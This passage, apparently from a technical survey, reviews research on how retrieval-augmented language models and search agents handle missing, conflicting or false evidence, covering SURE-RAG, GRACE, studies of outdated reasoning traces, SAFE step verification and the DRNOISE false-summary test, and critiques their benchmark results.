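The term u combines uncertainty, disagreement, conflict and missing support, and β sets how much u lowers the score, s. The system answers if "supported" is the most likely label and s reaches a threshold, τ. For example, if P(supported) is 0.80, β is 0.2, τ is 0.70 and u is 0.3, the score is 0.74 and the system answers. If conflicting passages raise u to 0.9, the score falls to 0.62 and the system abstains.

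However, DeBERTa never reads two passages together, so no step checks whether they connect. For the candidate answer 1952, the profile of Marren might count as support because it names the firm of Marren and Brandt, and Brandt's obituary might count because it gives the year. No step would then detect that Brandt and the designer are different people. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that harder multi-step questions may require reading passages together.

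### What SURE-RAG achieved

Qiu and colleagues built 4,026 examples from 900 groups of HotpotQA questions. In some, the evidence was complete. In others, they removed a necessary fact, substituted passages on the same topic that lacked the answer, or supplied only distractors. For the refuted cases, they kept the evidence and changed the candidate answer, for instance by swapping a name or date. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels:

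| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Highest passage score | 0.595 |
| Word overlap alone | 0.610 |
| Average passage score | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o as judge (438 examples) | 0.728 |
| DeBERTa reading all passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.908 |

SURE-RAG clearly beat the simple ways of combining scores, but its tie with the joint reader depends on search scores that came partly from how the researchers built the benchmark. Real systems don't have this signal. SURE-RAG fell to 0.837 without those scores and to 0.835 with scores from an ordinary keyword search, both well below the joint reader. Removing the conflict or disagreement measure made almost no difference, so the experiment gives little evidence that those measures are useful.

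For selective answering, Qiu and colleagues ranked the examples by score and measured how often the evidence supported the answers they kept:

| Share answered | Highest passage score | Average passage score | SURE-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68.2% | 74.1% | 83.6% |
| 50% | 59.5% | 62.2% | 64.0% |
| 70% | 46.6% | 46.5% | 45.4% |

SURE-RAG's advantage disappears at 70% coverage, but no method could have done much better there. Judging by the figures, only about a third of the test examples had a supported answer, so even with a perfect ranking, only about 47% of the answers given at that coverage would be supported. The results at 30% coverage are more informative because a perfect ranking would make no errors there, while about one in six of SURE-RAG's answers lacked support.

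The method also transferred poorly. On HaluBench, which contains longer and more natural answers, SURE-RAG's F1 for detecting unsupported answers was 0.334, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o. A checker trained on examples with facts neatly removed may miss the gaps that occur in ordinary use.

### How GRACE trains answering and abstaining together

SURE-RAG leaves the answering model unchanged. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train one model both to answer from evidence and to indicate when the evidence is missing.

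They first ran each training question through five kinds of retrieval, ranging from one that always finds the gold evidence to one that picks passages at random. For half of the questions, they added the gold evidence if it was missing, replacing the lowest-ranked passages. For the other half, they replaced any gold evidence with distractors. Because the distractors came from different retrievers, some closely resembled the question. The model therefore couldn't identify insufficient evidence just by checking whether the passages were off topic.

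The model then chooses between two formats. It can quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient and rely on its own knowledge. The reward has three stages:

- An output in neither format earns 0.
- A valid format earns 0.5, and the training stops there if the model made the wrong choice about sufficiency.
- The right choice adds 1. If the evidence is sufficient, the model earns a further amount for how closely its quotation and answer match the references.

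In GRACE, the model may still offer a best guess after declaring the evidence insufficient, but the guess receives no reward. "Abstention" can therefore mean an answer with a warning, and the warning does not protect a user who overlooks it.

The reward also favours answering when the model is unsure. Let p be the probability that the evidence is sufficient, and c the extra reward the model expects for its quotation and answer. Trying to answer earns 0.5 + p(1 + c) on average, and abstaining earns 0.5 + (1 − p). Answering pays more when:

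p > 1 / (2 + c)

If c is 0.5, the model should answer whenever the estimated chance that the evidence is enough is above 40%. In medicine or law, where a wrong answer may do far more harm than a refusal, developers would probably want a higher threshold.

### What GRACE found

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues tested GRACE on 500 HotpotQA questions and 1,451 questions about research papers from QASPER. Each prompt contained three retrieved passages. A question counted as unanswerable if the search had missed the gold evidence. The table gives the percentages of answerable questions that models answered correctly and of unanswerable ones where they declined or gave a warning, as judged by another language model:

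| Model | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 89.5 | 60.8 | 78.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 27.4 | 89.2 | 70.6 | 30.7 |
| Llama 8B, GRACE | 88.9 | 44.6 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| TrustAlign-8B | 22.6 | 88.7 | 9.7 | 97.6 |
| ARENA-8B | 87.8 | 0.0 | 69.2 | 0.4 |

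For Qwen3-4B, GRACE raised overall accuracy from 77.8% to 81.2% on HotpotQA and from 72.5% to 74.4% on QASPER. On QASPER, the model handled about 82 more unanswerable questions properly but answered about 55 fewer answerable ones correctly. The HotpotQA gain amounts to 17 questions, and some of it may be chance because the researchers trained each version only once.

Two earlier training methods, TrustAlign and ARENA, each taught models only half of the task. TrustAlign-8B answered only about 116 of the 1,200 answerable QASPER questions correctly, although it looks like the safest model in the table because it declined nearly every unanswerable one. ARENA's reward did not account for missing evidence, and its 8B model almost never abstained.

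Further experiments on HotpotQA separated the effects of the data and the reward. When Zhao, Zhu and colleagues stopped adding and removing gold evidence, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.0% with the retriever used in the main test. With a retriever not used in training, accuracy was 80.6%, three points lower than GRACE's. Adding and removing gold evidence therefore seems to help the model cope with an unfamiliar retriever.

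Rewarding only exact matches instead of partial ones barely changed overall accuracy, which was 80.4%. But the overlap between the model's quotations and the gold evidence fell from 70.4 to 21.8 on a 100-point scale. The model still mostly answered when it should and gave the right answer, though its quotations had become a much poorer guide to the evidence.

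## When a model's earlier reasoning conflicts with the evidence

GRACE and SURE-RAG evaluate a set of passages that stays the same until the model answers. In practice, the set can change after the model has started to reason, because an agent runs a second search, a filter removes distractors, or someone corrects a document. The model's earlier reasoning trace then becomes another source, which can contradict the passages now in the prompt.

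Suppose passage A gives the bridge's opening year as 1941 because of a typing error. The model reads the passage and ends its reasoning trace with 1941. The town archive then corrects the passage to 1934, and the model has to answer from a prompt that contains both the corrected passage and the old trace. If it answers 1941, no current passage supports the answer.

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) created hundreds of conflicts between a model's earlier reasoning trace and the current evidence. They measured evidence-following, the share of conflicts in which the answer agrees with the evidence and not with the trace.

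### Two versions of the evidence and two traces

The method extends the editing test. Instead of changing a passage and rerunning the model from the start, Li and colleagues kept the old reasoning and changed the evidence beside it:

1. They took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue that need two linked facts. A language model proposed a false answer of the same type, such as another city for a city, and they substituted it for the right answer throughout the gold evidence.
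2. The same language model then answered from each version separately. They kept a pair of versions only if it gave the original answer from the original text and the new answer from the edited text. This left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.
3. Each tested model reasoned about both versions and produced a trace for each. A pair stayed in that model's test only if each trace stated the answer from its own version and not the other one.
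4. They combined each version with each trace and had the model give a short answer.

Applied to the bridge, the design has four combinations:

| | Trace concludes 1934 | Trace concludes 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence gives 1934 | Agreement on 1934 | Conflict: 1934 follows the evidence, 1941 the trace |
| Evidence gives 1941 | Conflict: 1941 follows the evidence, 1934 the trace | Agreement on 1941 |

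In half of the conflicts, the current evidence is the edited, false version, so evidence-following measures how well a model responds to its prompt, not whether it answers truthfully.

### Continuing from the trace or making a separate call

Li and colleagues obtained the answers in two ways. In continuation, the model receives the question and the current evidence, followed by the old trace in the space reserved for its own thinking. The thinking ends there, and the model writes a short answer. In a separate answer call, the program sends a new request with thinking switched off. The message contains the question, then the trace, then the evidence. The model writes no new reasoning in either case.

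The table gives evidence-following as a percentage, with gold evidence only unless the column mentions distractors:

| Dataset and model | Continuation | Separate call | Separate call with distractors | Separate call, trace after evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 78.0 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 37.8 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 60.1 | 45.5 | 28.8 |
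| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b | 11.8 | 62.1 | 41.3 | 41.8 |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 9.5 | 59.5 | 52.7 | 22.9 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 10.7 | 40.7 | 25.3 | 13.5 |

On HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in 24.0% of conflicts when it continued from its earlier reasoning trace and in 78.0% when it answered in a separate call. Across the three models and two datasets, the separate call raised this rate by 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points. When the trace and the evidence agreed, the separate call lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B and raised it for Qwen3-14B.

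Continuation also did badly when the current evidence was the true version. On HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b repeated the false answer from its trace in 61.7% of those conflicts, compared with 9.4% in a separate call. Larger models did only somewhat better. On the HotpotQA pairs shared by all four sizes of Qwen3, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the evidence 8.7% of the time in continuation, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so 21.4% of the time.

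What a model learned in training, its parametric knowledge, probably matters too. Li and colleagues tested a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with separate calls on 149 HotpotQA pairs. It followed the evidence in 77.9% of conflicts when its trace contained the made-up answer, but in only 38.9% when its trace contained the original one. A trace that matches parametric knowledge may be harder to overturn. Some edited passages may also have still implied the original answer because the editing missed a detail.

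Distractors made the separate call less effective. HotpotQA has eight distractors for every two gold passages, a noise ratio of 80%, and MuSiQue has up to 18 distractors for each two-step question in this test. With distractors, Qwen3-14B on both datasets and gpt-oss-20b on MuSiQue followed the old trace more often than the evidence. The traces were unchanged, so the distractors can only have affected the answer stage.

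### Why the order of the prompt matters

Continuation and the separate call differ in whether the trace sits in the thinking space, whether the trace or the evidence comes last, and what the instructions say. To isolate the effect of order, Li and colleagues moved the trace after the evidence in the separate call and changed nothing else. On HotpotQA, this reduced evidence-following by 36.4 points for Gemma4-E4B and 31.3 for Qwen3-14B, which is most of the gap between the two configurations. The drop was only 7.2 points for gpt-oss-20b, so the thinking space and the instructions mattered more for that model.

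When a model was told that the trace was its own earlier reasoning, it followed the evidence more, by 3.2 to 7.7 points, and did not rely more on the trace.

Tsui (2025) found a related effect without retrieved documents in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then checked whether the model still reached the right answer. For 14 open models without built-in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's reply. Moving the error also changed its position in the conversation, so this experiment can't separate the effect of whose message contained the error from the effect of where it appeared.

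However, a new message isn't always the best place for new information. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) corrected mathematics and programming problems while open models were still reasoning about them. The models often treated the correction as doubtful and continued with the original problem, and performance suffered most when corrections came late. Wu and colleagues then inserted the correction into the model's reasoning, with a sentence written as if by the model confirming that the correction came from the user. This worked slightly better than a new user message. However, these models could keep reasoning after the correction, while those tested by Li and colleagues had to answer at once.

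### Why deleting the trace can't show which source an answer follows

Researchers often test whether a model uses its reasoning by deleting the trace and measuring how far accuracy falls. Li and colleagues did this on the pairs where trace and evidence agreed. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, deletion lowered accuracy by 4.7 points both in continuation and in a separate call. The test therefore showed no difference in how much the two configurations use the trace, although evidence-following was 24.0% in continuation and 78.0% in a separate call. For all three models on both datasets, the drop in accuracy differed between the configurations by at most 4.7 points.

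The test fails for the same reason that removing one retrieved passage at a time can fail. The trace and passage A both give 1934, so the model can get the answer from either one. Deleting the trace also doesn't show what the model would do if the trace gave 1941.

Deletion can even suggest that a model ignores its evidence when, in a conflict, it follows the evidence more often than not. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro's trace and the gold evidence disagreed, the model followed the evidence 58.4% of the time. Yet removing the trace changed 23.9% of its answers, while removing all the evidence changed only 6.9%. Most of its traces already contained the answer, so it could do without the passages.

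Most of a trace's value is in its conclusion. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B scored within 2.0 EM points of their full-trace results when given only the final line, and removing only that line lowered their scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points. An outdated trace is harmful because its conclusion is wrong. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the right answer in the trace with the title of a distractor and left all the evidence in the prompt. Depending on the dataset and the size of the Qwen3 model, 39.9% to 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong.

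When Li and colleagues replaced the reasoning trace with quoted gold sentences cut to the same length, EM fell by at most 1.5 points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points on MuSiQue. For these questions, short quotations that a reader can check may be as useful as free-form reasoning. But the researchers selected the sentences using the datasets' labels, and a working system would have to find them itself.

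### An instruction to verify compared with fresh reasoning

The simplest remedy for an outdated trace would be to tell the model to check it. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-14B on its 638 usable HotpotQA pairs. They warned the model that the reasoning might be outdated, and told it to check each step against the evidence and answer from the evidence if the two disagreed.

In another version, the model receives the current evidence and the old trace, which is labelled as notes that may be outdated or wrong. It then writes a new trace before answering.

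| Method | Followed the evidence | Followed the trace | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 14.1% | 72.2% | 76.8 |
| Continuation with the instruction to verify | 12.9% | 73.6% | 77.0 |
| Separate call | 60.1% | 34.0% | not reported |
| Fresh reasoning | 86.6% | 4.4% | 145.4 |

The token counts include the old trace, which averaged 68.1 tokens. The remaining answers matched neither source or both.

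The instruction didn't help. Fresh reasoning came close to the 90.2% accuracy the model had reached when it first reasoned about the same evidence. It used about twice as many tokens, but the traces are so short that this added only about 70. On MuSiQue, the model followed the evidence 10.7% of the time in continuation, 9.8% with the instruction, 40.7% in a separate call and 80.8% with fresh reasoning.

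This experiment tested one instruction on one model, and the set-up left the model little room to follow it. The prompt ended the thinking section right after the old trace and started the answer. The model then wrote about nine tokens, enough to give a name but not to compare each step with the evidence. The instruction might work better if the model could write out its check.

Other studies suggest that the wording of the check also matters. *When to Rethink* (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, check its own answers to questions about images. Accuracy changed with the wording, and the best wording differed between datasets. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a general instruction to verify raised a GPT-5.4 search agent's score under noise from 12 to 28 out of 100, and more specific guidance raised it much further.

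Giving a model room to reason is not enough by itself, because the model can write that it is checking the evidence without doing so. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about an image, then swapped it for a similar one with a different answer. They added a line in the model's own voice about checking the image again, and the model continued from there. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 34.1% of questions correctly, compared with 88.8% when it had only the new image. When the request to check again came in a user message instead, accuracy rose to 85.4%.

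A similar cue did work in Tsui's experiment, where adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%. But most of those errors were in arithmetic or other mathematics, which a model can recheck without going back to a source.

### Removing distractors before the model reasons

If a written conclusion is hard to overturn, distractors should do much of their harm while the model is still reasoning. NoisyBench measured how much accuracy models lose among distractors, but not at which stage they lose it. Li and colleagues separated the stages by removing the distractors at different times. These are EM scores on 2,000 MuSiQue questions:

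| Model | Distractors throughout | Removed only at answer time | Removed before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.6 | 33.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 39.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.9 | 37.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5 | 44.8 | 49.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 49.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, removing the distractors only at answer time raised EM from 35.0 to 39.5, while removing them before reasoning raised it to 47.0. The evidence at answer time was the same in both cases, so the additional 7.5 points came from a better reasoning trace.

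Late removal helped Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-4B the most. This may be because they produced no trace for 38.9% and 61.2% of MuSiQue questions, respectively, and an empty trace contains no conclusion to overturn.

A small part of the gain came from restoring missing gold passages. Li and colleagues shortened the longest MuSiQue prompts, which removed at least one gold passage from 171 of the 2,000 questions, but the versions without distractors included those passages. When those questions were excluded, Qwen3-8B's scores followed the same pattern, at 36.6, 41.1 and 47.8. The differences were smaller on HotpotQA, where the scores were 50.9, 52.8 and 55.7.

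These gains show what an ideal filter could do, because the researchers chose the gold evidence using the datasets' labels. A real filter has to work without those labels and could remove a gold passage by mistake. A model may do worse without a gold passage than with a dozen distractors.

Sometimes a model receives the right passage only after it has reasoned from bad ones. To simulate this, Li and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b reason from distractors alone, then selected the 1,578 HotpotQA questions it got wrong both in continuation and in a separate call. Adding the gold evidence alongside the old trace corrected 4.1% of the answers in continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. Having the model write a new trace from the gold evidence corrected just under 50% in both. An agent that finds an important document late would therefore probably do better to restart its reasoning than to add the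 document and continue.

### Small models that checked themselves without passages

Fresh reasoning worked for Qwen3-14B because the model had the current evidence to reason from. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, compared the benefit of such evidence with that of self-checking. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B answered questions from HotpotQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC (school science), producing 10,734 traces under four conditions:

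- an ordinary prompt to solve the problem step by step;
- the same prompt with helpful text, which the study calls retrieval;
- the same prompt with an instruction to review the reasoning for flaws after solving;
- the same prompt with an instruction to verify each step before proceeding.

Language models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the average became the trace's score. Advani reports the effects as Cohen's d:

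d = (average score with the change − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

Retrieval improved reasoning with effect sizes of 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K and 0.51 to 0.93 on HotpotQA (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large), but had almost no effect on ARC. Reviewing the reasoning afterwards lowered the score by 0.14 on average, and verifying each step lowered it by 0.15.

The comparison favours retrieval, however, because the helpful text was supplied without a search. For HotpotQA, this text was the supporting sentences, and for GSM8K and ARC it was a breakdown of the correct solution. The published self-checking prompts add an instruction but no passages, so the models could compare their steps only with the question and their parametric knowledge. The results support supplying evidence before asking a small model to check itself, but they don't show how well it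 would check retrieved documents.

The study also measured the quality of the reasoning rather than the accuracy of the answers. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with a reasoning trace that scored below 0.8, the study's threshold for flawed reasoning. These scores are somewhat uncertain because the main text and the appendix name different judges and different settings for generating the traces.

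### How SAFE checks each step against the passages

Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, gave the passages to a separate checker and let it intervene before the trace reached a conclusion. The procedure has four steps:

1. The answering model writes one small step. The step either takes a fact from one named passage or draws one inference from earlier steps.
2. The verifier reads the question, the passages and all the steps so far. It accepts the new step or names the type of error, explains it and gives guidance on what to do next.
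3. If the verifier rejects the step, the answering model tries again, up to three times.
4. The process continues until the model gives an answer or has written ten steps.

Each step must express a single relation between two things, such as "Tessary Bridge in Port Venn, opened in, 1934". One of Kwon and colleagues' examples involves a near miss like passage B. In answering a question about the location of Lake Eden, a model placed the lake in New York because of a passage about a town called Eden. The model approved this step when it checked itself, but SAFE's verifier rejected it and cited a passage that put Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada.

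The verifier is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on about 11,500 examples of correct and faulty steps. A larger model wrote many of the faulty steps by inserting errors into sound reasoning.

Kwon and colleagues tested SAFE with five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from 2Wiki, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Each question came with ten passages, including all the gold evidence. Another language model judged accuracy and accepted answers with different wording. These are the averages:

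| Method | EM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no verification | 48.9 | 76.7 |
| Self-verification | 52.4 | 75.2 |
| SAFE | 61.5 | 85.6 |

SAFE improved both EM and accuracy. Self-verification raised EM, but it lowered accuracy for four of the five models. The main results list a rise in accuracy from 66.6% to 74.3% for the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, but that figure is doubtful because a smaller test and a re-marking by a second judge both show falls of roughly eight to ten points.

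SAFE's advantage probably comes more from the verifier's training than from its being a different model. The verifier and one of the answering models were both built on Qwen3-8B. That answering model scored 80.6% without verification, 77.5% when it checked itself and 86.3% with the trained verifier.

The verifier also partly plans the answer, because its guidance can specify which fact to look up next. With Gemma-3-12B, guidance alone gave an accuracy of 85.5%, close to the full system's 86.2%, while explanations of the errors alone gave 81.9%. The verifier learned to plan from training questions in the same three datasets, and might do it less well on unfamiliar documents.

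The choice of test questions may have helped too. Kwon and colleagues removed questions if their software couldn't find a complete path through the gold passages to the answer, which excluded about 14% of the MuSiQue questions. Many of the removed questions were faulty, but some were sound, and the remaining questions suit a verifier that looks for such a path.

SAFE improved newer models less, raising Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 86.7% to 90.0%. These gains amount to nine and ten more correct answers out of 300 questions, 100 from each dataset. SAFE also typically needs more than ten model calls per question, although storing the parts of the prompt that don't change avoids 89% of the repeated processing.

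In another test, Kwon and colleagues removed one gold passage and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing. Averaged over three models, accuracy was 44.9% without the additional search and 85.8% with it. The researchers did not add false documents, which SAFE, like VeriCite, could accept as support.

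## One false summary among true records

*DRNOISE*, a July 2026 test of search agents, covers false documents, which the tests of SAFE left out. The researchers keep all the true records in the collection and add a single document that states a wrong answer. The true records are enough to prove that document wrong, but an agent has to find and combine several of them, while the false document gives its answer in one sentence.

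### Two chains of records and one article

One of the 100 questions asks which supplier held a current safety certification on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The right answer is Brindle Components, which is an invented company like the others in the test. No document states this, but an agent can work it out from either of two chains of records:

- The first chain starts with a vendor directory that gives Brindle the code V-73 and a competitor, Orison Fabrication, the code V-18. Other records list when certificates expire, which shipments belong to which supplier, and when each shipment was due and arrived.
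- The second chain starts with a payments table, in which account AC-204 pays Brindle and AC-771 pays Orison. Payment, certification and gate records then lead to the same answer.

In the clean condition, the agent searches a collection that contains these records and many background documents. In the noisy condition, the collection also contains an article from a made-up trade publication, ProcurementPulse, which names Orison as the supplier that met both requirements. The article looks ordinary, and only the records show that it is wrong. It resembles passage E, the travel blog in the bridge example, but here no document like passage A states the correct answer directly, so the agent has to work it out from the records.

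The questions cover ten kinds of task, including choosing a date, ranking three candidates and adding up costs. There are 1,650 true records and 100 false summaries, or about 16 true records and one false summary per question. Each search returns five passages of up to 512 tokens, and the agent can make up to 100 tool calls.

### Conditional deference

An agent may give a wrong answer in the noisy condition because it can't solve the question at all, because it makes an unrelated mistake, or because it adopts the summary's answer. To isolate the last cause, the researchers measure conditional deference:

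conditional deference = questions answered correctly without the false summary but with its false value once it is added / questions answered correctly without it

In one run, GPT-5.4 answered 81 questions correctly without the false summaries. With them, it gave the false value for 68 of those 81, so its conditional deference was 84.0%. It stayed correct on 12 of the other 13 and made a different mistake on one. It also gave the false value for all 19 questions it had missed without the false summaries, but conditional deference excludes these because the model hadn't shown that it could solve them.

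Ten of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so any valid wrong answer matches the false value. These questions don't account for the result, because the model's conditional deference was still at least 87.3% without them.

The table gives averages over three runs, as percentages:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
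| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

The four stronger models lost between 66 and 88 points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7.3 points, but it started at only 13.0, so the drop was more than half of its correct answers. Its conditional deference is also very uncertain because it is based on about 13 questions per run, so a single question changes it by nearly eight points.

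Gemini 3.5 Flash did best under noise, but its results varied by task. In one run, it still answered seven of ten questions correctly when it had to rank candidates or find the one that met all the criteria. It got none right when it had to look up a code name, select a set of items or add up costs, although it had answered nine or ten of each correctly in the clean condition.

### Fewer searches

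In the run described above, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record along with the false summary in all 100 noisy attempts. But the average number of searches fell from 7.1 in the clean condition to 4.5 in the noisy one, and the share of attempts that retrieved every document in at least one chain fell from 45% to 16%. The researchers conclude that the model fails mostly because it stops too early, treating the summary as an answer rather than a claim to check.

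A complete chain is a strict measure of whether the model had enough evidence. In the clean condition, GPT-5.4 answered 81 questions correctly but completed a chain in 45 attempts, so at least 36 correct answers came without one. For those, the model may have combined records from both chains or ruled out the few other candidates.

Early stopping doesn't explain every failure either. Of the 16 noisy attempts that did retrieve a complete chain, 10 still ended with the false answer. The researchers examined three failures in detail, chosen to show different problems:

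- On a question about a code name, the model stopped after two searches, when the records it had found were compatible with both the true answer and the false one.
- On a question about company branches, it found a record showing that the battery at the Brookmere branch was under maintenance, which ruled that branch out. It answered Brookmere anyway.
- On another supplier question, it found records that identified Palisade Coatings as the right answer. They also showed that a shipment from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06. The model answered Rook Machining after nine searches, four more than it had needed to reach the right answer in the clean condition.

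In the last case, the model searched longer than before and found everything it needed, so an instruction to keep searching might not have helped. Three hand-picked cases can't show how common this is.

### What different instructions achieved

The researchers then added one of three instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt. The first is a generic instruction to make sure that the retrieved documents support the answer, and to "keep searching to confirm rather than stopping at the first plausible answer". The second is a warning that summaries may state an answer directly, with an instruction to follow the underlying records if the two disagree. The third is a requirement to cite at least two separate records, and summaries don't count as records.

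| Instruction | Correct out of 100, noisy | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| Generic request to verify | 28 | 69.1% |
| Warning about summaries | 67 | 19.8% |
| Two records required | 64 | 21.0% |

The generic request more than doubled the number of correct answers, but the model still gave the false value for most of the questions it could solve. In one case where the request helped, the model had originally searched twice and returned the wrong code name. With the request, it searched ten times, found that the summary conflicted with the filing records, and answered correctly.

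The instructions about summaries worked much better, so GPT-5.4 can often resolve the conflict when told where to look. But they are not a fair general defence because they describe the trap. Every document in this test that states an answer outright is false, so a rule to distrust such documents can never mislead the model. Elsewhere, a summary may be right and the records outdated or mistyped. The researchers treat these two results as an upper limit on what prompting could achieve and do not propose the prompts for deployment.

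Other tests of generic instructions found modest effects or none. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, gave search agents documents that were true but answered a slightly different question. For example, the question might ask which film officially won Best Picture, while the document reported which film the presenters first announced. They told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question's conditions fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports. The share of responses that answered the wrong question fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so the model often replaced one wrong answer with another.

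Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that write long reports. Telling the agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until other sources confirmed it lowered the share of reports endorsing a false conclusion from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, added eight paraphrases of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages. Qwen2.5-7B's conditional deference was 61.0% with a defensive prompt and 58.8% without one. Li and colleagues instructed Qwen3-14B to verify an outdated reasoning trace, which also failed.

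These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show why the same kind of instruction works in one case but not another. One plausible reason is that asking a model to verify helps only if the model can act on the request. GPT-5.4 could search again, whereas Qwen3-14B had to answer immediately.

Models can also recognise a false document when asked about it directly and still rely on it. Zhu and colleagues kept a misleading document only if five models with access to a search engine all classified it as misleading. Three of those models then powered the research agents. When the collection for each task contained three such documents, the agents endorsed the false conclusion in 50% to 76% of their reports.

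### When the true answer is just as easy to find

The false summary answers the question in one step, which gives it an advantage unrelated to trust. *DRNOISE* measures this advantage by replacing one of the two chains with a document that states the right answer directly. GPT-5.4's noisy accuracy rose from 12 to 63 out of 100, and its conditional deference fell from 84.0% to 35.8%, a much larger improvement than the generic instruction produced. Even so, the model followed the false document on about a third of the questions it could solve, although an equally direct document contradicted it.

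This gives some reason to have a model write out what the records imply before it answers, as in a premise list. A note that Orison's second shipment was late, for example, would be as easy to use as the article. But the model can write that note only after finding the shipment record and matching it to the right company.

The false document's apparent authority also mattered. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 deferred to the false answer on 84.0% of the questions it could solve when the answer came from the trade publication, and on 82.7% when it came from an official audit report. An anonymous forum post had less influence, but GPT-5.4 still deferred to it on 54.3%. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern for reports. On average, 61.0% endorsed the false conclusion when it came from a high-authority institution, compared with 46.2% when it came from a low-authority one. The gap was much larger for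 Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, with rates of 54% and 8%.

Switching to keyword search, which matches words instead of meanings, reduced GPT-5.4's correct answers in the clean condition from 81 to 23, because keyword search was bad at finding the terse records. It still found the false summaries, which use the same words as the questions. In the noisy condition, all 23 correct answers changed to the false value.

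### With every record in the prompt

In all of these tests, GPT-5.4 had to find the evidence as well as weigh it. In one further experiment, the researchers removed the search tool, put all the records from both chains into the prompt for each question, and had GPT-5.4 answer in a single call. It answered all 100 questions correctly. When they added the false summary to the same prompt, it answered 91 correctly, gave the false value for eight and made a different error on one.

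Of the experiments in *DRNOISE*, this one is the closest to a model checking passages already in its prompt, and its result is much more encouraging than the rest. GPT-5.4 resolved most of these conflicts without any instruction about summaries. Its conditional deference was 8.0%, compared with 84.0% when it had to search.

As a search agent, GPT-5.4 switched to the summary's false value on 68 questions. When it had all the records along with the false summary, it missed only nine questions in total, so it was able to reject the summary and answer correctly on at least 59 of those 68.

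However, this prompt was unusually clean. It contained about 16 relevant records and one false document, a noise ratio of around 6%, whereas the HotpotQA prompts that Li and colleagues used had a noise ratio of 80%. There were no random distractors and no hard negatives from the background collection. The records were also complete, and two separate chains led to the same answer. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 can reconcile a false summary with a full set of good records, but it didn't test the model with half of those records missing or with dozens of similar ones around them. The researchers ran this experiment only on GPT-5.4, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek V4 Flash or MiMo v2.5 would recover as much.

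The difference between 8.0% and 84.0% does not isolate the effect of early stopping either, because the full-evidence prompt also always supplied both chains and did not require the model to read snippets spread over several searches. When the model found one complete chain by searching, it still gave the false answer in 10 of 16 attempts. The sample is small and may contain the harder questions, but it suggests that evidence is less useful somewhere in a long search history than all in one place.

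### Finding a refutation and using it

A later version of the paper separates these two problems mathematically. Call a record a refutation if its contents rule out the false answer, either alone or together with other records the agent has found. The probability that the agent gives the false answer is then:

d = (1 − r)δ0 + rδ1

Here, r is the probability that the agent finds a refutation before it stops. The agent gives the false answer with probability δ0 if it stops without a refutation and δ1 if it has found one. The formula adds the probabilities of reaching the false answer in these two cases, so it holds for any agent.

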